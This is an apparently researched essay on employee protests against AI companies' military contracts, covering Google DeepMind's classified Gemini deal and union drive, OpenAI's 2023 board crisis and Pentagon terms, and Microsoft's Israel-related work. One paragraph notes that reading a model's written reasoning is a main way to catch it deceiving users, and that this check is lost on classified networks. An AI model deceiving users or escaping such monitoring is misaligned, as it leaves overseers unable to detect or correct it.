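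The Nimbus protesters had much less support than the Maven campaign, and a sit-in gives an employer a better excuse for dismissal than a letter does, so the dismissals do not show that Google would have fired people for signing a letter. The dismissals probably made some employees more cautious, but they also publicised the contract. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026, first heard of Nimbus because of the dismissals.

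Israel's use of the technology is in dispute. Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Nimbus provides AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. According to HR NEWS, Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians.

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the division, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. TIME magazine, which revealed the letter that August, reported that the signers also wanted DeepMind to investigate claims that militaries were using its technology and to create a new governance body. Managers replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, but they did not end the contracts.

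Nine months later, Google removed the promise behind that reply. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles, which no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. Turner points out that Hassabis later said in an interview that nothing about the principles had changed. The new test is whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. That could still rule out a weapons contract, but employees can no longer point to a category of work that Google has promised to refuse.

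### Alex Turner's search for ten people

Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, began his campaign after Department of Homeland Security officers shot two people dead in January 2026 and he learned that Google sold cloud services to parts of that department. He first wanted Google to end those sales. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" terms, he switched to trying to stop Google from signing such a contract.

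Turner first considered how other protests had failed. Google had already ignored a large petition about its work for immigration agencies, and he guessed that its executives had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and strikes. He doubted they would care much even if 100 randomly chosen research engineers resigned. AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he thought ten of those people might achieve what 100 ordinary engineers could not.

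Turner then decided that he might need only Dean. Dean, Google's 30th employee, was jointly leading the work on Gemini. He had publicly criticised the immigration authorities and signed the pledge against autonomous weapons. He was presumably rich enough to leave, and nearly any technology company would have hired him. Turner thought losing him would be a disaster for Google.

Having Dean act alone also had a practical advantage. If several senior people threatened to resign together, Google could offer some of them retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million. Once a few accepted, the rest would not know who was still committed, and the group might fall apart. Turner found several senior employees who indicated they would back Dean if he acted. In Granovetter's model, their thresholds were low but above zero, so they needed Dean to go first.

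Turner sought support from ordinary colleagues mainly to encourage Dean. In late February he posted messages about the Pentagon's demands in a DeepMind discussion channel. More than 125 people reacted to one message with a heart, and he then wrote privately to people who had reacted. Within a day or two, about 250 staff at DeepMind and Google Research had signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a contract without limits.

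The petition asked for protection from mass surveillance only for Americans, which matched Anthropic's position. Turner later regretted having given up so much before negotiations started. His own proposal asked for more, and ran to 25 pages. Its main provisions were:

| Part of the proposal | How it would have worked |
|---|---|
| Limits on use | No targeting without human control and no untargeted profiling of people, but missile defence allowed |
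| Review body | Seven members appointed by the chief scientist, two of them from Google Cloud |
| Delay | No more than ten days for each contract |
| Overruling the body | Allowed, but Google would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report |
| Closing the body | Advance notice, with disclosure of any unresolved violations |

Under the proposal, executives could still have signed any contract, but doing so quietly would have been harder. Turner included some provisions, such as a right for the review body to appeal to Alphabet's board, only so that he could give them up in negotiations. Lawyers who specialise in military and surveillance matters told him the proposal was sound.

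On 9 March Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic after Turner asked him to, a considerable step for an executive whose company had said nothing publicly. Over lunch eight days later, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not described the rest of the conversation.

Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. They referred him to junior colleagues, who liked it but said a response would take months. In January the Pentagon had given its AI contractors 180 days to accept the new terms, so the response might have come too late. The senior staff never gave Turner their assessment.

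He also looked for help outside the company, hoping that well-known AI researchers could influence DeepMind staff who respected them. One was Stuart Russell, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Turner reports that at a conference in Paris, Russell agreed to push the organisation he leads, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, to support AI companies facing government coercion, and promised a poll of its members. Neither a statement of support nor the poll appeared. Researchers who have praised a cause in public may still be reluctant to oppose a particular government over it, because they are afraid or doubt that it would help.

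Senior managers repeatedly told Turner that Google would not accept "any lawful use" terms. Employees who believed this had little reason to risk their jobs by protesting, and by the time they learned it was false, Google had signed the contract.

His efforts may have had an effect he did not initially intend. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018. The brief Dean and other employees signed added to their worries that Google might pull out again. A protest can therefore make a company less attractive to a customer even if executives ignore it. It also gives those executives a reason to show the customer that they can control their staff.

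Turner concluded from the final contract that Dean had probably never threatened to resign, since such a threat should have won at least some binding limits. This is a guess, because Dean could have made the threat in private and lost if Google feared the government more than losing him. Turner's theory that a few hard-to-replace people could stop a contract is still plausible, but nobody is known to have tested it, including the people with leverage whom he tried to persuade.

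### The classified contract

As rumours of a deal spread in late April, about 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified AI work. Turner signed it, although he would have allowed some classified work. News of the contract came out on 27 April, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 that night because Google had not told its staff.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the contract's main terms. The Pentagon can use Gemini on its classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers who have studied this wording say it does not bind the Pentagon. Google cannot veto a lawful use, and it has to adjust its safety settings if they prevent the government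 from doing something lawful.

These terms seem weaker than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. He added that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee.

The word "lawful" also allows more than it may seem to. American agencies can legally buy data about people's movements and purchases from commercial brokers. An AI system could combine those records into a detailed profile of each person, which would amount to legal mass surveillance.

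Turner also objected on safety grounds. One of the main ways to catch a model deceiving its users is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google's staff could not do this on classified computers, which are cut off from Google's own, and he doubted that the military would have staff trained to do it instead. The Pentagon could train some, but he saw nothing in the arrangement that would make it do so.

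Signatures on the letter rose to about 1,000 by early May. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and planned to continue. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly mention the new contract and that many colleagues still did not know about it. The researcher no longer hoped to stop the deal, but wanted staff to use what little leverage they had to get managers to be more open about it.

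### Google's case for military work

Google's main argument is that democratic countries need good AI to defend themselves. In the post he co-wrote in February 2025, Hassabis said that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on technology that supports national security. If an authoritarian state would otherwise have better military AI, refusing to help could do more harm than agreeing.

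Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider told The New York Times in April that the company supported the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes her as saying Google was proud to be one of many companies supporting national security. According to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*, Google reviews public-sector contracts against its principles, gives employees ways to raise concerns, and forbids retaliation against those who use them.

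There is also a commercial argument for the contract. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have accepted similar terms, so Google's refusal would not have kept AI out of classified systems. Refusing might have led the Pentagon to treat Google as it treated Anthropic. Google has more to lose from a hostile administration than Anthropic because it sells more to the government and is fighting antitrust cases.

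Hassabis has a more personal reason for staying involved. When he sold DeepMind, he wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trusting anyone. He later told his biographer that it was more useful to build trust with Google's leaders and have a seat "at the table" when they made decisions.

Turner accepts much of the argument about democracies but denies that it justifies these terms. Google could have offered the Pentagon the uses it found acceptable and refused the others, or lobbied Congress for legal limits. He also asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms when it does not know what the military is doing with Gemini. Hassabis had a seat at the table throughout the negotiations, but the contract contains no binding concession to the employees who objected. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse in ways outsiders could not see.

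Defense officials would reply that elected governments, not engineers, should decide how to use weapons within the law. This is the strongest argument for Google's position, at least where the law is adequate. It is less convincing for surveillance that uses purchased data, which Congress has not specifically addressed.

### The people who left

Turner left on 9 June. He had no other job, did not approach rival labs, and turned down OpenAI's safety team when it contacted him. He had suspected since February that he might leave, but he thinks he would have stayed a few months longer if Google had not signed the contract. When he left, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android phones.

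In August Dean left to help found the start-up Discovery Loop. Pichai had tried to persuade Dean to stay. No public evidence links the departure to the Pentagon, though Turner welcomed it as consistent with the 2018 pledge.

Dean's exit does not tell us much about Turner's theory. To have leverage, an employee has to offer to stay if the employer changes course, and there is no sign that Dean did. Google kept the contract, and nobody has reported that it offered to change the terms to keep Dean.

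Liguori resigned in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. After Google dismissed the Nimbus protesters in 2024, she bought a Palestine hoodie and wore it to the London office because she did not know what else to do. She considered not returning from maternity leave. Then a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with people organising a union.

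That colleague's exit therefore gave the protest a new organiser, an effect that Hirschman's warning about losing the best critics does not account for. Liguori stayed for another year and helped to organise a demonstration outside the office in February 2026. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon contract became known, using sick leave and holiday. By the time she resigned, she thought petitions were not enough and said, "We should have gone on strike this year."

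Andreas Kirsch resigned at about the same time over how Google governed its military work. He doubted that the company could monitor how the US military used its models, particularly on classified systems. He and Liguori both drew attention to DeepMind's lifetime non-disparagement clause, and they achieved more on the clause than on the contract that had led them to resign.

Some current and former employees told the BBC they feared that speaking publicly about military work would hurt their careers. Google has not publicly punished anyone for signing the April letter, but it is hard to check whether the fear is justified, because managers can also affect careers through promotions and assignments, which outsiders rarely hear about.

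### The union drive at DeepMind

London staff began organising after Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. The Financial Times reported that April that about 300 had sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, they want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries and to restore the pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

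In early May 2026 the CWU announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with them. The vote is weak evidence of other staff's views, because people who join a union usually want their employer to recognise it. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise at that stage.

The CWU and another union, Unite, gave Google ten working days to respond. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that on 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a public body that helps employers and workers settle disputes. The offer opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) notes that this delayed any attempt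 to force recognition through the legal procedure.

The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that managers had passed the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as a formality. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. On 12 November, nearly six months after Google's refusal, the unions applied for statutory recognition to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides such cases.

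The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application by the two unions, under the same procedure, to represent staff at Google UK.

#### How the ballot would work

Union recognition became easier to win on 6 April 2026. According to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a government notice, unions no longer have to show in advance that most workers are likely to support them. They must still have enough members to apply, traditionally at least 10% of the workers concerned. In a ballot they now need only a majority of the votes cast, whereas previously at least 40% of everyone entitled to vote also had to support them.

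The change could decide the result at DeepMind. Steinhorn puts the number of eligible staff at 1,200, so before the change the unions would have needed at least 480 votes in favour. Now, if only the 300 people who sought to join the CWU in 2025 voted in favour, the unions would win as long as fewer than 300 voted against. The organisers hope more than half of eligible staff will vote, which would make it harder for managers to dismiss the result.

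A high turnout could also defeat the DeepMind unions. In November, British staff at Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, rejected a union by 75.3% to 24.7%. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports that 93.2% of them voted. With the same turnout, the DeepMind unions would need about 560 votes to win. Rockstar's staff were not voting on military contracts, but the result shows that an active campaign can be much less popular than it looks.

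A separate change in the law lets unions into workplaces. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to let Prospect, another union, recruit at its British offices, including its main London site at King's Cross. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the DeepMind ballot would happen soon, but no date was public as of 5 December.

#### What a recognised union could bargain over

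Even if the unions won the ballot, Google would not have to discuss its customers with them. *Schedule A1* of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines bargaining under statutory recognition as negotiation about pay, hours and holidays. In its own *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, Unite the Union asks workers to support bargaining on only those subjects.

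Google relies on the same definition. Steinhorn reports that managers first told staff unions were undemocratic, and now argue that employees can bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* also describes business strategy and corporate governance as outside the scope of bargaining.

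Courts have interpreted the definition more generously than some employers would like. The airline Jet2 argued that it did not have to negotiate with its pilots' union over most of a proposed system for drawing up rosters, because "pay, hours and holidays" covered only the specific rights of individual workers. A High Court judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal sided with the pilots in *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). Most of the proposals related to hours or holidays because they affected when pilots had to work.

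This helps the DeepMind staff only a little, because a right to refuse military projects concerns what people work on rather than their hours. Another part of the same act defines collective bargaining more broadly, to include the "allocation of work" between employees. That definition would fit their demand well, but Schedule A1 expressly excludes it. The unions could try to connect the demand to pay, for example by asking that nobody lose a bonus for turning down a project. It is hard to see how they could connect the Israeli contract to pay, hours or holidays.

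The law lets the two sides agree to discuss other subjects. A recognised union could offer to accept a smaller raise in return for a right of refusal. This would reverse the compensating differential, since staff would give up pay for work they find less objectionable. Google might accept this if it feared losing researchers, but no tribunal could force it to.

A union can also organise a strike without the employer's recognition if it holds a proper ballot and gives notice. The dispute must mainly concern matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. Google could call a strike to change its policy on Israel political, so a strike for the right to refuse military projects would be easier to defend in court.

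DeepMind staff have also discussed the "research strikes" described earlier. A research strike could cost them less than a full strike, but British employers can generally refuse to pay people who do only part of their job. If Google withheld all their pay, research strikes would be much less attractive. Nobody is known to have held one, and Liguori told Steinhorn that staff were not close to a strike of any kind.

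### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

| | Project Maven | Classified Gemini contract |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | about 4,000 | about 600, later 1,000 |
| Share of the parent company's staff | nearly 5% | about 0.5% |
| Known resignations | about a dozen | at least four |
| Value | about $9 million at first | not public |
| What staff asked for | cancel a contract that was due to expire | refuse a new one |
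| Result | Google did not renew | Google signed |

The 2026 protest was much smaller, especially as a share of staff, because Alphabet had grown from about 85,000 employees to around 190,000. A company can ignore 0.5% of its staff more safely than 5%. But nearly 5% of DeepMind's staff signed the May 2024 letter, and Google did not give way then either. This suggests that a petition needs more than the support of a respectable share of the people closest to the work, though numbers may still matter, since 5% of one division is much less threatening than 5% of the whole company.

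Tighter control of internal communication may explain part of the fall in signatures. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had learned from that dispute and had closed many internal mailing lists and its social network. Without these channels, staff may be less likely to hear about contracts they would object to. Turner still collected 250 signatures in a day or two by watching who reacted to his messages, so organising was possible within DeepMind, but reaching the rest of the company was probably much harder than in 2018.

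Laura Nolan also blames the defeat on layoffs. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and people who worry about finding another job have good reason not to annoy their employer. This explanation fits Google as a whole better than DeepMind, which, according to Steinhorn, has had no layoffs for years and worries about losing researchers. If layoffs were the main reason, DeepMind's staff should have had more success than their colleagues elsewhere. They have protested more but have not stopped a contract.

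The value of the contracts explains little by itself. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and three other AI companies worth up to $200 million each. The full amount would have been 0.05% of Alphabet's revenue that year, which was about $400 billion. Maven was an even smaller share of revenue in 2018. However, executives also consider the future business that a first contract could bring. Google was willing to give up some of that business in 2018, when its cloud division was small. By 2026 Google was competing hard for government customers, and the Pentagon had made clear that companies had to accept its terms to do classified work.

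Amazon and Microsoft were ready to take over Maven in 2018, but Google withdrew anyway. Rival suppliers made more of a difference in 2026, because OpenAI and xAI had accepted "any lawful use" terms before Google signed. Google could then present the terms as normal for the industry, and employees could not easily argue that their company was doing something unusual. If Google and OpenAI had both refused in February, the Pentagon would have found it harder to punish Anthropic. Turner thinks a refusal by a company as large as Google could have encouraged others, although he accepts that xAI would have signed.

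Government pressure is the clearest difference between the two cases. Nobody threatened to exclude Google from federal business for leaving Maven. Before signing the Gemini contract in 2026, Google had watched the administration do this to Anthropic, and it signed less than two months after the formal designation. In the calculation set out earlier, the threat raised the cost of refusing the government, perhaps by billions of dollars, and even many resignations might not have outweighed that.

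But the threat doesn't fully explain Google's shift. Google dismissed the Nimbus protesters in 2024 and dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. Its leaders had evidently already decided to seek more military work and tolerate less opposition to it. Google was already unlikely to refuse the Pentagon, and the threat gave it another reason not to.

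Google still turns down some military work. It stopped bidding for a drone contract around the time it signed the Gemini deal, apparently because of its internal ethics review. Nobody has shown that staff pressure was responsible. Reviewers and employees can object to a drone contract because its purpose is obvious, but Google's staff would not know whether a general model on a classified network was summarising supply records or choosing targets.

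## Collective pressure at OpenAI, at Microsoft and across companies

In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign, whereas fewer than one in 20 Google employees had signed the letter against Project Maven. The OpenAI staff got what they wanted within two days, the clearest success for collective pressure at a frontier lab, but they were defending their chief executive and the value of their own shares. Later protests attracted far fewer people and usually asked companies to give up business.

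### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI, according to coverage of the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). The board did not publish these accusations at the time, so most employees had to judge its decision without knowing the reasons.

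By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed too. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

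Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. His testimony is unusually direct evidence that a threat to leave can change a decision, because he helped make the decision.

Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, so nobody needed to look for work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had worried about employees leaving en masse. He had also wanted to stop Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman from joining Google or starting a new AI company, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Fortune (2023) reported that the software company Salesforce offered to match the pay and shares of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Its chief executive extended the offer to staff on American visas.

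The staff also made a simple demand, and anyone could see whether the board had met it. Losing 97% of the staff would have destroyed most of OpenAI's value, and the directors had only a few days to respond. With six months, they might have hired replacements or persuaded some of the signers to stay.

The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was partly a bluff. Wccftech, citing Business Insider, reports that most did not want to work there because they would have missed out on OpenAI's shares and other benefits. But the board could not know how many would leave, and Microsoft's offer made it risky to assume that few would.

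The number of signatures probably exaggerates how strongly people felt. Some employees told Business Insider they had felt pressure to sign. According to Piedmont Exedra, former director Tasha McCauley testified that the board had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup". Helen Toner, another former director, later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Once several hundred people had signed, even someone with a high threshold in Granovetter's model may have felt safer signing than not signing.

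OpenAI's investors were also trying to bring Altman back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, so the staff were not solely responsible for his return. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, so the board would have been under great pressure even if only half the staff had signed the letter.

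### Why the revolt is a poor guide to other protests

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" without him. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected a lower price or no sale at all. The Information reported that after Altman returned, the sale was back on track and investors expected to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or even more. If current staff had sold $1 billion of stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each.

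Suppose an engineer hoped to sell $1 million of shares. The sale would go ahead if Altman returned, but would probably collapse if he didn't, whether or not the engineer had signed the letter. Signing therefore helped to protect the $1 million and carried little risk, since OpenAI could hardly fire nearly all its staff.

An engineer with $1 million of unvested shares who threatens to resign over a military contract is in the opposite position. They would lose the shares by resigning, and if the company gives in, the shares they keep may be worth less because the company has lost a customer. The revolt shows how much power a lab's staff have when they act together, but it provides little evidence that they would do so against their own financial interest.

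It also weakened the people trying to restrain the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced. OpenAI dissolved two of its safety teams the following year. But employees who cared about safety could have had good reasons to sign. If everyone had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled an almost empty company, and the same people would have continued the same research for an employer with no non-profit board above it.

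### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI's staff had less success when they objected to one of Altman's own decisions. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told a staff meeting on the afternoon of 27 February 2026 that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. The company announced it hours later. Gizmodo reports that by then 96 employees, about 2% of the workforce, had signed an open letter asking their leaders to continue to refuse military use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

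Several OpenAI employees publicly criticised the company's Pentagon deal. Leo Gao, who works on AI safety, accused OpenAI of accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing", according to Fortune (2026). Research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote that he did not think the deal was worth it. Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* quotes an unnamed employee who said many colleagues respected Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. The employee said many also accepted the need to support the government but thought OpenAI had rushed the contract.

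On Monday 2 March OpenAI announced that it and the Pentagon had agreed on stricter wording. The table compares the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | Published on 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking of Americans with it |
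| Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | Would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No change |

The rule on purchased data covers the legal form of mass surveillance described earlier. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who later assessed Google's contract, said the new wording significantly improved the terms on surveillance but did not address autonomous weapons. Words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" could also let the Pentagon argue that it had collected Americans' data by accident while looking for someone else. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn, asked for independent lawyers to analyse the new terms.

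OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because it supplies the models only through the cloud, and such a weapon would need one running on the device. This is a reasonable technical point about drones, but a model in a data centre could still help to choose targets.

### Whether staff or customers changed the terms

OpenAI was losing users that weekend as well as arguing with its staff. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday as on Friday. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold, and by Monday, for the first time, more Americans were downloading Claude than ChatGPT.

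The lasting damage was probably much smaller. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but that left only 2% fewer than a week earlier. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash After Pentagon AI Deal* mentions reports that 1.5 million subscribers left within 48 hours, without giving a source for the figure. But when Altman reopened the contract, he could not have known how long the losses would last.

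Three pieces of evidence help separate the influence of staff from that of customers and the press. First, OpenAI signed the contract despite the staff petition's 96 signatures, and changed it only after the public reacted. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that, after a widespread backlash, Altman approached Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to rework the contract.

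The wording of the amendment also suggests that the petition was not its source. The staff had asked for limits on surveillance and on autonomous killing but got only the first. Their letter's main demand did not mention purchased data. Anthropic had reportedly sought guarantees of this kind in its talks with the Pentagon, so OpenAI probably took the idea from the legal debate over those talks.

Google, by comparison, signed weaker terms in April, after hundreds of its employees had objected, and is not publicly known to have tightened them since. Nolan reports that Google's contract received much less scrutiny than OpenAI's, even inside the company. However, a smaller proportion of Google's staff had protested, so comparing the two companies cannot completely separate the effect of public anger from that of staff anger.

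Staff opinion still seems to have mattered to Altman. Fortune thought some of his public messages that weekend were meant to calm his own employees. He also admitted in an internal post, which he later published, that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Most likely, public anger made OpenAI reopen the contract, and unhappy staff gave it another reason to do so quickly. OpenAI also gave up little by changing the contract. It kept its customer, and the Pentagon, which had just cut off Anthropic, needed a supplier and said it had never intended to spy on Americans.

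Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned on 7 March. OpenAI had announced the new terms five days earlier, so her departure cannot have caused them. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* quotes her view that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She called her complaint a governance concern, according to Futurism, and said she still had deep respect for Altman.

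No further change to the contract was reported after Kalinowski left. Her resignation may have put little pressure on OpenAI because the company did not need her for the Pentagon work, and she had objected mainly to a rushed decision that it could no longer undo. She planned to keep working on "responsible physical AI".

OpenAI lost a more senior researcher the same week, when Max Schwarzer, a vice-president of research, joined Anthropic. exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying he wanted to return to hands-on research and support friends there "at this important time". He may have meant the dispute, but did not say so. If OpenAI's leaders suspected that the contract was driving researchers to a rival, his departure could have worried them more than Kalinowski's.

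Altman did not offer staff any lasting say. At a meeting on Tuesday 3 March, he told them that OpenAI did not make operational decisions for the military. He said an employee might approve of one strike and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

### Two protests at Microsoft

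Microsoft has sold software to armed forces for decades. Two protests by its staff, six years apart, had opposite results.

In November 2018 the US Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $479 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers. The headset overlays digital images on the wearer's surroundings. In February 2019 more than 100 employees, roughly 0.1% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract. Some engineers had worked on HoloLens before the contract, believing it would help people such as architects and surgeons. They objected that nobody had asked whether they were willing to help build a weapon.

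Nadella rejected the request within days, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already said that employees with ethical objections could ask to move to other work, which gave the objectors a way to avoid the project without resigning.

In 2021 the Army agreed to a much larger deal for the headsets, worth up to about $21.9 billion over ten years. But soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea, and in 2025 the defence company Anduril took over the programme. Technical problems probably did more than the letter to end Microsoft's leading role.

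The second protest concerned Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. A group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, had campaigned since 2024 for the company to end that work. Less than 1% of staff supported its petition. In April 2025 two employees disrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebrations, and the company dismissed them. In May Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

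On 6 August The Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. Protesters set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters that month and then occupied Smith's office, and the company fired four more employees. On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report.

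The article seems to have mattered more than the protests. More than a year of campaigning had led to a review that cleared the company, but Microsoft withdrew the services seven weeks after the article. Smith credited The Guardian's reporting, not the protesters. The protesters had kept the issue in the news, though, and may have made the article harder for Microsoft to dismiss. Some shareholders were also asking questions.

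Staff may have had more influence as sources than as protesters. The Guardian's reporting drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people inside the company. An engineer can pass a document to a journalist without the support of many colleagues, and the company can't undo the leak by replacing the engineer. But the engineer risks dismissal and a lawsuit, and most of the whistleblower laws described earlier would give little protection.

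Microsoft also had an easier decision in 2025 than it had over the Army headset, because its terms of service already forbade customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The headset contract broke no rule, and Microsoft was openly proud of it. A published commitment therefore seems to help protesters, which may be why Google's removal of its weapons pledge mattered so much to DeepMind's staff.

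The concession was narrow, as Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had quickly moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre and that intelligence sources expected it to use Amazon's cloud instead. As with Project Maven, the work may have largely continued with another supplier after one company withdrew.

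### Letters signed by staff of several companies

Staff at one company can do little if a competitor will take the contract. In principle, they could solve this by acting with the competitor's staff, as people at several labs have tried to do in three open letters.

#### The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published a letter arguing that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public about risks, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Only four of the signers, all anonymous, still worked at OpenAI, where they made up well under 1% of the staff.

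The signers asked AI companies to end agreements that forbid criticism about risk, provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and outsiders, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other methods fail. Platformer complained that the signers gave few details of what was wrong. They could reply that they were objecting to the restrictions that keep people from giving such details.

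OpenAI dropped the worst parts of its exit agreements two weeks before the letter, which therefore cannot have caused the change. Later in 2024, the company published its policy on raising concerns. California's SB 53 and Senator Grassley's bill contain protections like those the signers wanted. The thirteen signers could not have forced a lab to do anything by threatening to leave, and most had already left. They probably had some influence because politicians were looking for proposals and because these reforms would burden a company very little.

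#### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Most signers of the letter that 96 OpenAI employees had signed before the Pentagon deal worked at Google. It asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The organisers, who said they had no connection with any AI company, checked that signers were employees but let them remain anonymous to the public.

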